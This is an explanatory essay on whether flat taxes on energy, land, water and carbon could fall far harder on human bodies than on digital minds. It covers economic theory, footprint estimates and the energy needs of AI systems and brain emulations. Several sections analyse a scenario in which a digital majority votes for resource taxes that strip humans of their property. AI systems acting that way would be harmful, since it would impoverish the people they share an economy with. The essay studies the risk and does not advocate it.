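# Taxes on the energy, land and carbon footprint of biological bodies

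## What is the worry about taxing the resources that human bodies use?

A resource tax is a charge on the use of energy, land, water or another physical resource, or on the pollution that this use causes. Governments usually charge every user the same fixed sum per unit, such as a kilowatt-hour, a hectare, a cubic metre of water or a tonne of carbon dioxide. Everyone who pays such taxes today has a human body. Rich households use far more than poor ones, but their bodies need roughly the same food, warmth and water. Taxpayers' basic needs would no longer be so similar if minds running on computers joined the economy. Such a mind would need electricity, cooling and space in a server rack, and it might need much less of everything than a person does.

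Suppose a country taxes energy at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A retired woman with a house and garden uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. One rack of servers uses 600,000 and runs a thousand emulations, which are digital minds made by simulating particular human brains in detail. She pays $1,200 and each emulation pays $60, although the emulations' combined $60,000 would make the tax appear to fall mainly on machines. If she and they each have $12,000 a year to live on, the tax takes a tenth of her income and half a percent of theirs. At a dollar per kilowatt-hour, and with nobody cutting back, it takes all of hers and 5 percent of theirs. A tax on each square metre of ground would widen the gap, since her garden could hold many racks. These figures are invented, and estimating the real gap would require measurements of what people use and guesses about future hardware.

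### Digital minds and a digital majority

A digital mind is one that runs on computer hardware, whether built as an AI or copied from a brain. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) leaves open whether such systems are conscious and counts those that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence.

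*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) describes making an emulation by scanning a particular brain to record its cells and connections, then building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would remember the original person's past and could do that person's job. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. Hanson, an economist, expected emulations to arrive well before ordinary AI could do almost all jobs, which Hanson estimated was two to four centuries away. AI has since advanced much faster than that, so the first large population of digital minds will more likely consist of AIs. Emulations still matter to the argument because it is hard to justify denying property or a vote to something with a human being's memories and wishes.

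Either kind could multiply quickly. Software can be copied exactly, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the population can keep growing as long as the minds earn enough to pay for new hardware. It could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Hanson pictures trillions of emulations, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, in an economy that doubles every month or faster. Shiller's estimate for AI systems is lower, with possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and an uncertainty range of several orders of magnitude. In Shiller's median case, most are virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. Digital minds could outnumber the roughly eight billion people alive today by mid-century, but this is far from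 certain.

Digital minds could also outnumber humans without having most of the votes. A game character might pass Shiller's test and still have no legal standing. Shulman and Bostrom argue that democratic principles, if applied evenly, would entitle a digital supermajority to political control, including over transfer payments and property rights. They add that societies could change the rules, for instance by making a person who creates copies share one vote with them. Hanson expects emulations to weight votes by speed of thought. The typical emulation in his scenario runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a person's vote would count for about a thousandth of an emulation's. A digital voting majority would therefore require a legal decision to count digital minds as voters, as well as a great deal of hardware.

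Copying digital minds would also change how people earn a living. If an employer can add a worker for the price of the hardware, competition pushes wages down towards that price, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that a wage which keeps a digital mind running may be too low to keep a human alive. People would need other income. Hanson lists stocks, patents and real estate, and adds that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses growth theory to reach a similar conclusion. Under full automation, capital's share of income approaches 100%, so in the long run the distribution of capital alone determines the distribution of income, and people without capital would live on transfers.

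None of this requires a tax. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models humans and machines as two populations that both absorb resources to maintain themselves and to multiply. In the simplest version output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α sets how much output depends on T. Machines can stand in for people completely. As they become more productive, human wages and human numbers both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: machines have no property rights, or they have no use for the fixed resources that go into human consumption, or they cannot do without something that only human labour provides. At the point in this model that is best for people, they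 collect all the rent on T. That makes the rent on land and energy their lifeline, and a tax on land or energy can take it from them.

Governments, meanwhile, would be short of money. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches one. They propose relying first on consumption taxes and later, once autonomous AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, on taxing those systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also suggest that taxing the resources such systems accumulate may become desirable. These proposals are the opposite of the worry, since they aim to pay for human consumption. But they assume that the tax code is set according to human values, which a digital majority would put in doubt.

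### What a corrective tax is for

Economists usually defend taxes on pollution and resource use as a way to correct prices. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that decisions to consume, produce or invest often affect people outside the transaction in ways that prices do not fully reflect. A harm of this kind is called an external cost. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, adds the missing cost to the price. The textbook tax rate equals the external cost of one more unit.

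CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* uses the example of banana plantations. A ton of bananas sells for $400, and growing one more ton does $105 of harm to others. The government taxes the grower $105 a ton, which leaves the grower $295. If a ton costs $350 to grow, the grower earns $50 on it without the tax, even though its full cost, including the harm, is $455, more than the $400 price. With the tax, the grower would lose $55 on that ton, so does not grow it. A ton that costs $280 to grow is still grown, and should be, because its full cost of $385 is below the price.

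Under this rule the rate depends only on the harm, not on who causes it, how badly they need the product or how much revenue the treasury wants. A charge of $250 a ton on the same bananas would be a revenue tax, or something close to a ban. Most taxes are not set this way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that corporate income taxes, which apply to profits broadly, do not directly distinguish between socially beneficial and harmful gains.

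A carbon tax comes closest to the textbook rule, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whether it comes from a kitchen boiler or a power station that feeds a data centre. An energy tax is cruder because the harm from a kilowatt-hour depends on the plant that generated it, so a flat rate overcharges solar power and undercharges coal. The case for charging more when the grid is under strain is stronger. Water use does harm by drawing down a river or aquifer that others share, and that harm can be severe in a dry basin and close to nothing in a wet one.

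Land is the awkward case because "land tax" can mean two different things. A charge on land use can correct for lost habitat, or for the flooding that paved ground causes downstream. A tax on the value of unimproved land corrects no harm, but it is appealing because the quantity of land is fixed, so owners cannot respond by making less of it. Korinek and Lockwood count such taxes among those that raise money without distorting anyone's choices. Either tax could apply to the retired woman's garden, and a politician could honestly call either efficient.

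### A neutral rule and an unequal burden

A per-unit tax is neutral in that everyone faces the same rate. People who need more of the taxed thing still pay more: a flat tax on heating fuel costs a household more in a cold region than in a warm one. Between bodies and digital minds the gap could be much larger, and it would be harder to close. The woman can insulate her house or move to a smaller one, but her body has a subsistence requirement, the least amount of food, water and warmth on which it stays alive and healthy. A digital person, as *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes it, could be free from material need apart from the computing resources that run it. Even those are adjustable. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a millionfold above and below human pace.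 An emulation short of money can therefore run at half speed for about half the bill. A body has no such setting. (The same proportion means that a very fast emulation would use a great deal, so any comparison per mind depends on the speed one assumes.)

Expropriation means taking property, or nearly all its value, from its owner without adequate compensation. A tax can do this without seizing the property. Suppose the woman's land would rent for $12,000 a year, and buyers who want a 4 percent return will pay $300,000 for it. A permanent new tax of $11,000 a year leaves $1,000 of net rent, which lowers the land's price to $25,000. She still owns the land, but eleven-twelfths of its value has gone to the treasury.

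Governments have justified this sort of loss before by pointing to how much a group uses. In *48*, an episode of the AI podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Guive Assadi, a writer on AI and property, described Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native American nations. Jefferson reasoned that peoples who lived by hunting or low-yield farming occupied far more land, perhaps ten times more, than they would need if they took up modern agriculture, so the United States could acquire the rest and everyone would gain. Assadi calls the plan a "semi-coerced sale" and considers it economically rational, without claiming that it was just. An argument that a person's garden could house several thousand minds would have the same form.

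### The worry in five steps

Put together, the worry is a chain of five claims.

1. Bodies use more. A human body, with the home, food and transport that keep it going, takes far more energy, land and water than a digital mind does.
2. Governments charge by the unit. They set one rate per kilowatt-hour, hectare, cubic metre or tonne and make no allowance for what a body needs.
3. The burden falls on people. Once prices, rents and wages have adjusted, people have lost a larger share of their means than digital minds have, and the revenue does not come back to them.
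4. The justification succeeds. Voters, courts and officials accept the tax as a measure for efficiency or the environment.
5. The result amounts to taking people's property. People sell what they own to pay for what their bodies need, until little is left.

All five conditions have to hold. If clean power replaces fossil fuels, a carbon tax set by the textbook rule collects little from anyone's electricity use. An untaxed allowance large enough for each person's bodily needs would protect people's subsistence even if bodies used a thousand times more resources than digital minds.

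No single published work appears to set out the whole argument. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the difference in living costs and the digital supermajority, but they write at least as much about what humans would owe to digital minds as about the safety of humans. Korinek covers competition for land and energy but leaves out taxes. Korinek and Lockwood provide the tax theory but apply it to AI systems. The idea that AIs might vote to raise land taxes until people could no longer pay has come up in passing in online forums. The links between these ideas are inferences, and each needs to be tested separately.

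Some economists would reject this picture because they think ownership matters more than numbers. A review of Hanson's book on the economics site Econlib (2016) asks readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. It argues that nobody would call them marginalised, however few they were. This is a fair objection to judging by numbers alone, but taxes are an ordinary way for a majority to take a minority's wealth. Hanson offers a different reassurance, that emulations who share legal and financial systems with humans may be reluctant to expropriate them, much as people today rarely rob their retirees. A second Econlib review (2016) calls this argument much weaker than it looks.

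Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the fullest defence of the claim that AIs with property would have reason to leave human property alone. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars. Assadi argues that they don't mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and trade and investment would suffer. AIs that hold property would have the same reason for restraint. Filan objected that people who produce nothing are easy to exclude, since AIs that still do useful work need not conclude that they are next. Assadi replied that every generation of AI will probably become obsolete too, and will then be in the same position as humans.

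That reply is weaker against a resource tax than against outright seizure. Seizure has an obvious victim, whereas a digital mind that uses little energy could live under a uniform charge per kilowatt-hour indefinitely without fear of being next. But older minds on outdated hardware might use far more electricity for the same thinking, and they would have good reason to vote against the tax. It is unclear whether they would be numerous or rich enough to stop it.

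Assadi also tells the story of Yelü Chucai, an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning the country into pasture. Taxation spared lives there because the farmers' work produced the revenue. A retired person's land, however, yields the same rent after the owner has gone, so the revenue doesn't give a tax collector the same reason to spare the owner.

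## How much energy, land, water and carbon does one person use?

A person's footprint is the amount of a resource assigned to them, and it depends on the system boundary, the rule that decides which uses count. An American's body runs on about 100 watts, while an equal share of all the energy the American economy uses is about 8,600 watts. The food supply chain falls in between. Anyone comparing people with machines can pick whichever number suits their argument, so the body, its food supply chain and the wider economy need separate figures.

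### The body and its food

An adult who eats 2,065 kilocalories a day uses almost exactly 100 watts on average. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules, so the day's food provides 8.64 million joules, spread over 86,400 seconds. That adds up to 876 kilowatt-hours a year. Small, sedentary adults use closer to 80 watts, and people who do heavy labour use well over 150. The brain uses about 20 of the 100 watts. Most of the rest goes to the heart, liver, muscles and other organs, which a person must also feed to keep the brain alive.

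The energy in food came from sunlight, and energy statistics leave it out. They do include the gas that goes into fertiliser, the diesel in tractors and lorries, and the power for food factories, fridges and cookers. Most estimates of the share of the world's energy used this way fall between 15 and 30 percent, depending on which uses are counted. At a world average of about 2,300 watts per person, that is 350 to 700 watts, or roughly 3.5 to 7 watts of fuel and power for each watt eaten. This is the least certain of the present-day energy figures.

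### A share of the whole economy

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 72.93 gigajoules per person, or 2,310 watts averaged over the year. The average is 8,570 watts in the United States, 3,690 in the European Union and 850 in India. In eastern Africa it is 142 watts, not much more than the body's own metabolism, but the Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, so this figure leaves out the firewood that many households there gather for cooking.

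These figures are national totals divided by population. They include steel for export, offices, armies and the electricity used by data centres, so the "human" number already includes some machine use. They also change fast. Between 2015 and 2025, British energy supply per person fell 26 percent and China's rose 35 percent, while metabolism stayed the same. The retired woman in the opening example uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1,370 watts. That is almost fourteen times what her body uses, but well below the world average per person for the whole economy.

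### Land

Nearly all the land a person uses is farmland. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) gives a world total of 4,800 million hectares of agricultural land in 2023, of which about 1,600 million were cropland. About 8.1 billion people were alive that year, so each person's share was 0.59 hectares, a little less than a football pitch, with 0.2 hectares of cropland and 0.39 of permanent pasture. Houses, roads and workplaces add a few hundred square metres at most.

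Two-thirds of farmland is used for grazing. Much of that pasture is too dry, steep or cold for crops, so eating less beef and lamb would free land mainly for forest and wildlife. According to FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021*, cropland per person fell by 18 percent between 2000 and 2021, as the population grew much faster than the cropped area.

### Water

A person drinks two or three litres of water a day, or about a cubic metre a year. A modest standard of washing, cooking and sanitation needs around 50 litres a day, and households in rich countries commonly use 100 to 300. Food takes far more: as a rule of thumb, about a litre for each kilocalorie of plant food grown. At that rate, a 2,065-kilocalorie diet would need some 2,000 litres a day, or 750 cubic metres a year. Meat raises the total, because animals eat several kilocalories of feed for each one they yield.

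Most of this water is rain that falls on fields, and much of it would have evaporated from whatever else grew there. A tax on all the water in food would charge for that rain. Other people also want the water that farmers pump from rivers and aquifers, and farms account for about 70 percent of all water withdrawals. A tax on metered household water would miss most of a person's footprint, which can be 2,000 litres a day when their meter records only 150.

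### Greenhouse gases

Many comparisons between countries rely on EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database. Using its data, Schulz and Bozesan (2026), in *Annual Emissions Report*, calculated a world average for 2025 of 6.62 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per person. CO2 equivalent converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, here over a century. The median is 4.51 tonnes. Qatar emits 54.8 tonnes per person, about a hundred times as much as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at 0.545 tonnes. The table lists some of these averages beside the energy figures.

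| 2025, per person | Energy supply (watts) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 22,700 | 54.8 |
| United States | 8,570 | 17.5 |
| European Union | 3,690 | 7.1 |
| China | 3,630 | 11.1 |
| World | 2,310 | 6.6 |
| India | 850 | 3.1 |

*Energy: Energy Institute, converted from gigajoules a year. Emissions: Schulz and Bozesan.*

The European Union and China use almost the same energy per person, but China's emissions per person are over 50 percent higher, mainly because coal supplies 57 percent of its energy and 9 percent of the EU's. Both columns count energy and emissions in the country where the fuel is burned, so China's figures include the energy and emissions from making its exports.

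Carbon dioxide makes up 73.8 percent of the world total and methane 17.6 percent, according to an Argus Media report on the same database. Per person, that is about 4.9 tonnes of CO2, plus methane equivalent to another 1.2 tonnes. The CO2 figure agrees with EDGAR's *Country Fact Sheet* (2026), which lists 39.96 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 and 8.185 billion people, or 4.88 tonnes each.

None of these averages includes land clearing. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives the UN Environment Programme's total for 2025, including land clearing, as 58.4 billion tonnes, or 7.1 tonnes per person. The data are also less exact than one would expect from the decimals. EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) gave 53.2 billion tonnes for 2024. A year later, its compilers raised that figure by about 1 percent, which was more than the increase they found for 2025.

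### Why breath adds nothing to the total

These totals exclude the carbon dioxide people breathe out. A body that runs on 100 watts releases about 0.75 kilograms a day, or some 270 kilograms a year. That equals 5 to 6 percent of the average person's fossil CO2 emissions, so counting it would noticeably raise the total.

The carbon dioxide people breathe out doesn't count toward their carbon footprint because its carbon recently came from the air. A wheat plant takes carbon dioxide out of the air and makes starch from it. When someone eats the bread, their body burns the starch and returns the carbon to the air, often within a year or two of the plant absorbing it. The next crop takes it up again, so the cycle adds no carbon to the air overall. Burning coal, oil and gas does add carbon to the air, because that carbon had been underground for millions of years.

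The rest of the food chain does not balance in this way. Methane from cattle and rice fields contains recently absorbed carbon, but it traps far more heat than the same carbon would as CO2, and it lasts about a decade in the air. Clearing land releases carbon that trees and soil had stored for decades or centuries, and crops put little of it back.

In official inventories, governments count fossil CO2 in full. For animals, they follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In their chapter of those guidelines, *Emissions from Livestock and Manure Management*, Dong, Mangino and colleagues (2006) tell governments to estimate methane from animals' digestion, and methane and nitrous oxide from their manure. They leave out animals' CO2 because they assume its net amount over a year is zero. Inventories leave out the CO2 in human breath for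 the same reason. Land clearing falls under a separate land-use category. The UN climate secretariat reports that emissions in one group of industrialised countries have fallen by 19.3 percent without that category and by 23.6 percent with it (UNFCCC, 2026).

Goodland and Anhang disputed this zero in 2009, arguing that FAO had overlooked livestock breath as a source of greenhouse gas. *Livestock and greenhouse gas emissions* replied that this carbon belongs to a rapid biological cycle, so it is not a net source under the climate panel's rules. Herds have grown while the forests that could have absorbed the carbon have shrunk, which could be used to defend Goodland and Anhang's position. But inventories already record the lost forest under land clearing, so adding the animals' breath would count the same carbon twice.

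Researchers still measure the gross flow, partly because anyone who uses air samples to check a city's fuel consumption has to subtract what its residents and animals exhale. *The impact of human and livestock respiration on CO2 emissions* compared breath with fossil emissions in 14 cities. Breath equaled 38.2 percent of fossil emissions in São Paulo, over 10 percent in Delhi, Cape Town and Tokyo, and around 5 percent in most of the others. Readers could easily mistake these percentages for shares of the blame for warming, and *Carbon Footprint of the Pork Product Chain* comes close to doing so. It notes that carbon footprints leave respiration out, cites an estimate that respiration equals 5 to 10 percent of fossil emissions, and suggests research into whether ecosystems can absorb it all.

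Plants and soils already absorb far more carbon than people breathe out, which is about 0.6 billion tonnes a year. *Global patterns of human and livestock respiration* gives the carbon that plants respire as about 60 billion tonnes a year, and the carbon from decaying soil and litter as about 50 billion. If plants and soils were failing to take up what they and the people and animals that eat the plants release, the stock of carbon on land would shrink, and the land-use category is meant to count that loss.

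Breathing does warm the climate slightly. *Measurements of methane and nitrous oxide in human breath* points out that some people's gut microbes turn part of their food into methane, and that breath also carries nitrous oxide. Someone who exhaled 11,000 litres of air a day with ten parts per million of extra methane would emit 27 grams of methane a year. That has the effect of about one kilogram of CO2, compared with the average person's total of 6,620 kilograms.

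### How far the footprint could shrink

Clean electricity would make the largest difference. Fossil fuels supplied 86 percent of the world's primary energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, and burning them wastes roughly two-thirds of that energy. The average person therefore gets about 1,990 of their 2,310 watts from fossil fuels, but only about 660 of those are put to use. If wind and solar power supplied the 660 directly, the person would need about 980 watts in total for the same heat, light and movement. This estimate is rough because it applies the same rate of waste to every use, and a gas boiler wastes much less than a car engine.

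Most of the 4.9 tonnes of CO2 would also be eliminated. For a sense of scale, France emits 5.65 tonnes per person and Germany 8.01, although their living standards and climates are similar. Schulz and Bozesan attribute most of the difference to electricity, because France gets about two-thirds of its power from nuclear plants and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

Without fossil fuels, emissions would still be more than a tonne per person, mostly from food: methane from cattle and rice, and nitrous oxide from manure and fertiliser. A diet without beef, lamb and dairy would remove much of that, along with the need for pasture. Cropland could shrink too. Wheat yields average about 3.5 tonnes a hectare and a kilogram holds about 3,400 kilocalories, so a hectare grows 11.9 million kilocalories a year. A 100-watt body needs 754,000 kilocalories a year, which takes 630 square metres. Allowing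 for a more varied diet and some waste, a fairer figure is 1,000 square metres, about a sixth of today's farmland per person.

Food could also come from microbes that need no field at all. Electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Certain bacteria live on the hydrogen, and they build their cells from carbon dioxide and ammonia. Dried, they make a flour that is mostly protein, and the Finnish company Solar Foods already sells one as an ingredient. The power needed to feed one person this way depends on how much energy each step loses:

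- Splitting water keeps about 70 percent of the electricity's energy in the hydrogen.
- The bacteria keep about 40 percent of the hydrogen's energy in their cells.
- A person can digest about 75 percent of the energy in the cells.

Multiplied together, these percentages give 21 percent, so 100 watts of food takes 476 watts of electricity. Capturing the CO2, making the ammonia, and stirring and drying add perhaps 15 percent, for a total of about 550 watts, or 13 kilowatt-hours a day and 4,800 a year. The percentages are round assumptions. Better ones of 80, 50 and 80 percent, with 10 percent added, give about 340 watts, and worse ones of 60, 30 and 70 percent, with 25 percent added, give about 990 watts.

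No one lives on such food today. It has too much protein to be a whole diet, and makers have to remove much of its nucleic acid because it raises uric acid in the blood. A complete diet would also need fats and carbohydrates from other microbes or from chemical synthesis. The 550-watt figure is based on the assumption that these would take about as much energy to make.

Growing microbes for food takes less land and water than growing crops, but more energy besides sunlight. A solar farm that averages 10 watts per square metre of ground could power the microbes for one person's diet from 55 square metres, or 550 watts, and splitting water for them uses less than two litres a day. The fuel, fertiliser, processing and cooking for a plain plant diet might take 100 to 200 watts. Neither diet therefore has the lowest footprint on every measure. A tax on electricity would push people towards crops,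 a tax on land would push them towards solar panels and bacteria, and taxing both would make both diets expensive.

Other necessities add less than food does. In a cold climate, heating a small, very well insulated home with a heat pump might take an average of 20 to 50 watts, since the people inside also warm it. Clean water, light, washing and basic medical care might bring the total for these other needs to 150 watts. A living body then needs at least about 300 watts and 1,000 square metres of cropland, or about 700 watts and less than 100 square metres of solar panels.

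### What a body needs and what people have added

Only a small part of this consumption is strictly necessary for subsistence. A person needs about 100 watts of digestible food with enough protein, fat and vitamins, a few litres of drinking water a day, some more water for hygiene, and protection from cold and heat. The resources required to meet these needs depend on technology. For example, 100 watts of food can come from 2,000 square metres of cropland, from 630, or from a solar farm the size of a small flat.

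People use pasture mostly out of custom, since they can be healthy without beef, though herders on dry land often have nothing else to live on. The gap between 700 watts and the 8,570 used by the average American comes from wealth, habit and inefficient engines. The average Indian uses 850 watts, not far above the minimum a person needs. The eastern African figure is below even the lowest estimate of that minimum, which suggests that people there are going without things they need as well as burning wood that isn't counted.

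The floor also assumes equipment that most people don't have. The retired woman might in principle live on 2,600 kilowatt-hours a year and a plot of wheat and beans. But when an energy tax starts, her needs depend on the house and boiler she already owns, the food in the shops, and whether she can afford to replace anything.

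## Does a digital mind use less?

A digital mind's power draw is the computing it does each second divided by the computing its hardware does per joule. Engineers have measured the energy use of current AI systems, but it is hard to say how much of a system counts as one mind. Emulations are easy to count because each one copies one person, but nobody has built one, so researchers can only estimate how much computing it would need. A chatbot character may need less than a watt, while an emulation running on today's supercomputers might need 16 million watts.

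### Energy per prompt, token and task

The fullest measurement comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the power supplies of the machines that run the company's Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for spare machines kept idle for rises in traffic, and 0.02 for cooling and power conversion. The figure was 0.10 when they counted only the chips in the most efficient data centres. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model. A year earlier, the median prompt used 33 times as much energy.

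Other recent estimates for ordinary chat agree fairly well. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Felipe Oviedo and colleagues (2026) modelled large-scale services and got a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with the middle half of their results between 0.16 and 0.60. They argue that some prominent estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because those estimates assume conditions unlike those of a busy service. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer run from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours, but the five that describe a mainstream assistant or a large commercial service all fall between 0.24 and 0.42.

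Energy per token varies more. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Position* (2026) gives 3 to 4 joules for models about half that size, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range that works out to 0.4 to 7 joules. The larger model has the lower figure, so the estimation method and the way a service runs its chips must matter at least as much as size.

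Long tasks use far more energy than chat. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, uses about 4.7 watt-hours per answer in Bahi's collection, with a range from 1.1 to 34. An agent, which works through a task in many steps and rereads its growing notes at each one, uses about 150 watt-hours per task. That figure comes from a single source, The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, which is based on its author's personal usage logs. A small model on a user's own computer uses much less. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 watt-hours for a failed coding task and 0.35 for a failed web question. Adding agents usually increases energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared four set-ups on 15 combinations of task and hardware. A plain query with no agent used the least energy in 11 of them, and a team of four agents never used the least.

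### Counting minds instead of tasks

None of these figures measures what a digital mind uses. A service answers many people's prompts at once with the same chips and the same stored model, so no hardware is dedicated to one user's chatbot. One could call the whole model a mind, or each running copy, or each character a user returns to. Shiller's five traits, which include a stable personality and an ability to learn, fit the character best. A character's energy use depends on how active it is.

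| | Watt-hours a day | Average watts |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual friend, 50 short replies | 17 | 0.7 |
| Assistant, 50 reasoning answers | 235 | 10 |
| One developer's coding agents | 2,150 | 90 |
| A human body | 2,400 | 100 |

*Energy per reply and per developer's day: Bahi. The number of replies is an assumption.*

A programmer's agents thus use about as much energy in a day as the programmer's body does. The figure for the agents comes from two people's logs, ranges from 1,200 to 5,900 watt-hours, and may cover several agents working at once. The table also compares electricity with food. Today both take more than a watt of fuel for each watt delivered, and food takes more than electricity.

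A digital mind that never stopped thinking would use more energy than a virtual friend. If it produced 50 tokens a second at 3 to 4 joules per token, it would draw 150 to 200 watts. The full range of estimates per token gives about 20 to 350 watts.

One can also divide the machines' total energy use by the number of digital minds, as with the national figures for people. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 31 percent of it for servers built for AI. Those servers would draw an average of 20 gigawatts. If 200 million digital minds shared them, each would account for 100 watts, and if 2 billion did, 10 watts. This total includes training, which the figures per prompt leave out, but not the energy used to make the chips.

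### What an emulation would need

The usual estimates for brain emulation come from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For each level of detail, they listed what a computer would have to track and how often it would have to update that information.

A spiking network model simulates which neurons fire and when. For 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections, updated every thousandth of a second, the roadmap estimates that this takes about 10^18 operations a second. Modelling the electrical currents along each neuron's branches takes 10^22, and adding the concentrations of a hundred or so chemicals takes 10^25. Tracking single molecules would take 10^43. A coarser model, which treats neurons in groups, needs 10^15.

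*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) lists four supercomputers that could each do 10^18 operations a second in November 2025. The most efficient, JUPITER in Germany, draws 15.87 megawatts and does 63 billion operations per joule. A spiking-level emulation would need the whole machine, which uses as much power as 160,000 human bodies. The table shows how much more efficient hardware would have to become for one emulation to match the power use of a human body, at 100 watts, or a person's share of the world economy's, at roughly 2 kilowatts.

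| Level of detail | Operations per second | Power on JUPITER's hardware | Improvement needed for 100 watts | Improvement needed for 2 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 16 kilowatts | 160 times | 8 times |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 16 megawatts | 160,000 times | 8,000 times |
| Electrical currents | 10^22 | 160 gigawatts | 1.6 billion times | 80 million times |
| Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 160 terawatts | 1.6 trillion times | 80 billion times |

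*Operations: Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The other columns are worked out from JUPITER's efficiency.*

The figure in the last row is more than eight times the world's energy supply. The thousand emulations in the opening example share a rack that uses 600,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or 68 watts each. Emulating them at the spiking level on that much power would need hardware about 230,000 times as efficient as JUPITER.

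Nobody knows which row is right. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that high-density electrode probes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred. Calcium imaging, which films neurons lighting up as they fire, can follow up to about a million in a mouse, but a human brain has nearly a hundred billion. The energy estimate could also depend heavily on the choice of model. In the roadmap, a standard model of a neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, and a simplified one that reproduces most of the same firing patterns takes 13. If the simplified version preserves what matters about a person, energy use falls about a hundredfold.

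The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would take. At JUPITER's efficiency, though, 500 trillion operations a second draws 8 kilowatts, nearly as much power as the whole US economy uses per person. Emulations that lived in the same virtual town could share that power use.

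Sandberg (2016) wrote in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that assuming a number of operations first and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". The physicist Lawrence Krauss had argued in 2015 that a computer with a human mind's capacity would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculated that, at the efficiency of computers then in use, this implied about 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates of the brain's capacity. The same number of operations would take about 6 gigawatts on JUPITER's hardware.

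### How far hardware could improve

JUPITER's score is for high-precision arithmetic, which an emulation may not need. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 150 femtojoules, or 1.5 × 10^-13 joules, for one 16-bit operation on an ordinary silicon chip. At that rate, 10^18 operations a second take 150 kilowatts, still 1,500 times what a body uses. Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a byte takes 40, about the same as 270 operations. If only one operation in a hundred had to read a new byte from main memory, that would add 400 kilowatts.

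The laws of physics allow far more efficient computers. Erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. (Sandberg's paper uses 1.3 × 10^-21, which is too low.) If each operation erased 32 bits, a simulation at the spiking level would need only a tenth of a watt. One at the electrical level would need about 950 watts, which is more than a body uses but less than a person's share of the power used by the economy. A simulation at the level of cell chemistry would need 30 kilowatts even if each operation erased only one bit.

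The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in colder computers, but on Earth refrigeration uses up the energy saved. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits and could in principle use less than this minimum, though correcting errors also takes energy unless the machine runs extremely slowly and cold. Current computers are far from these limits. The brain runs a human mind on 20 watts, so that much power is enough in at least one physical form.

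Sandberg also cites a historical trend of the energy needed per operation halving every 1.57 years. At that pace, a 160,000-fold improvement takes about 27 years (17 halvings) and an 8,000-fold improvement about 20 years (13 halvings). The pace probably hasn't held, because chip designers can no longer shrink transistors without increasing the power each square millimetre draws.

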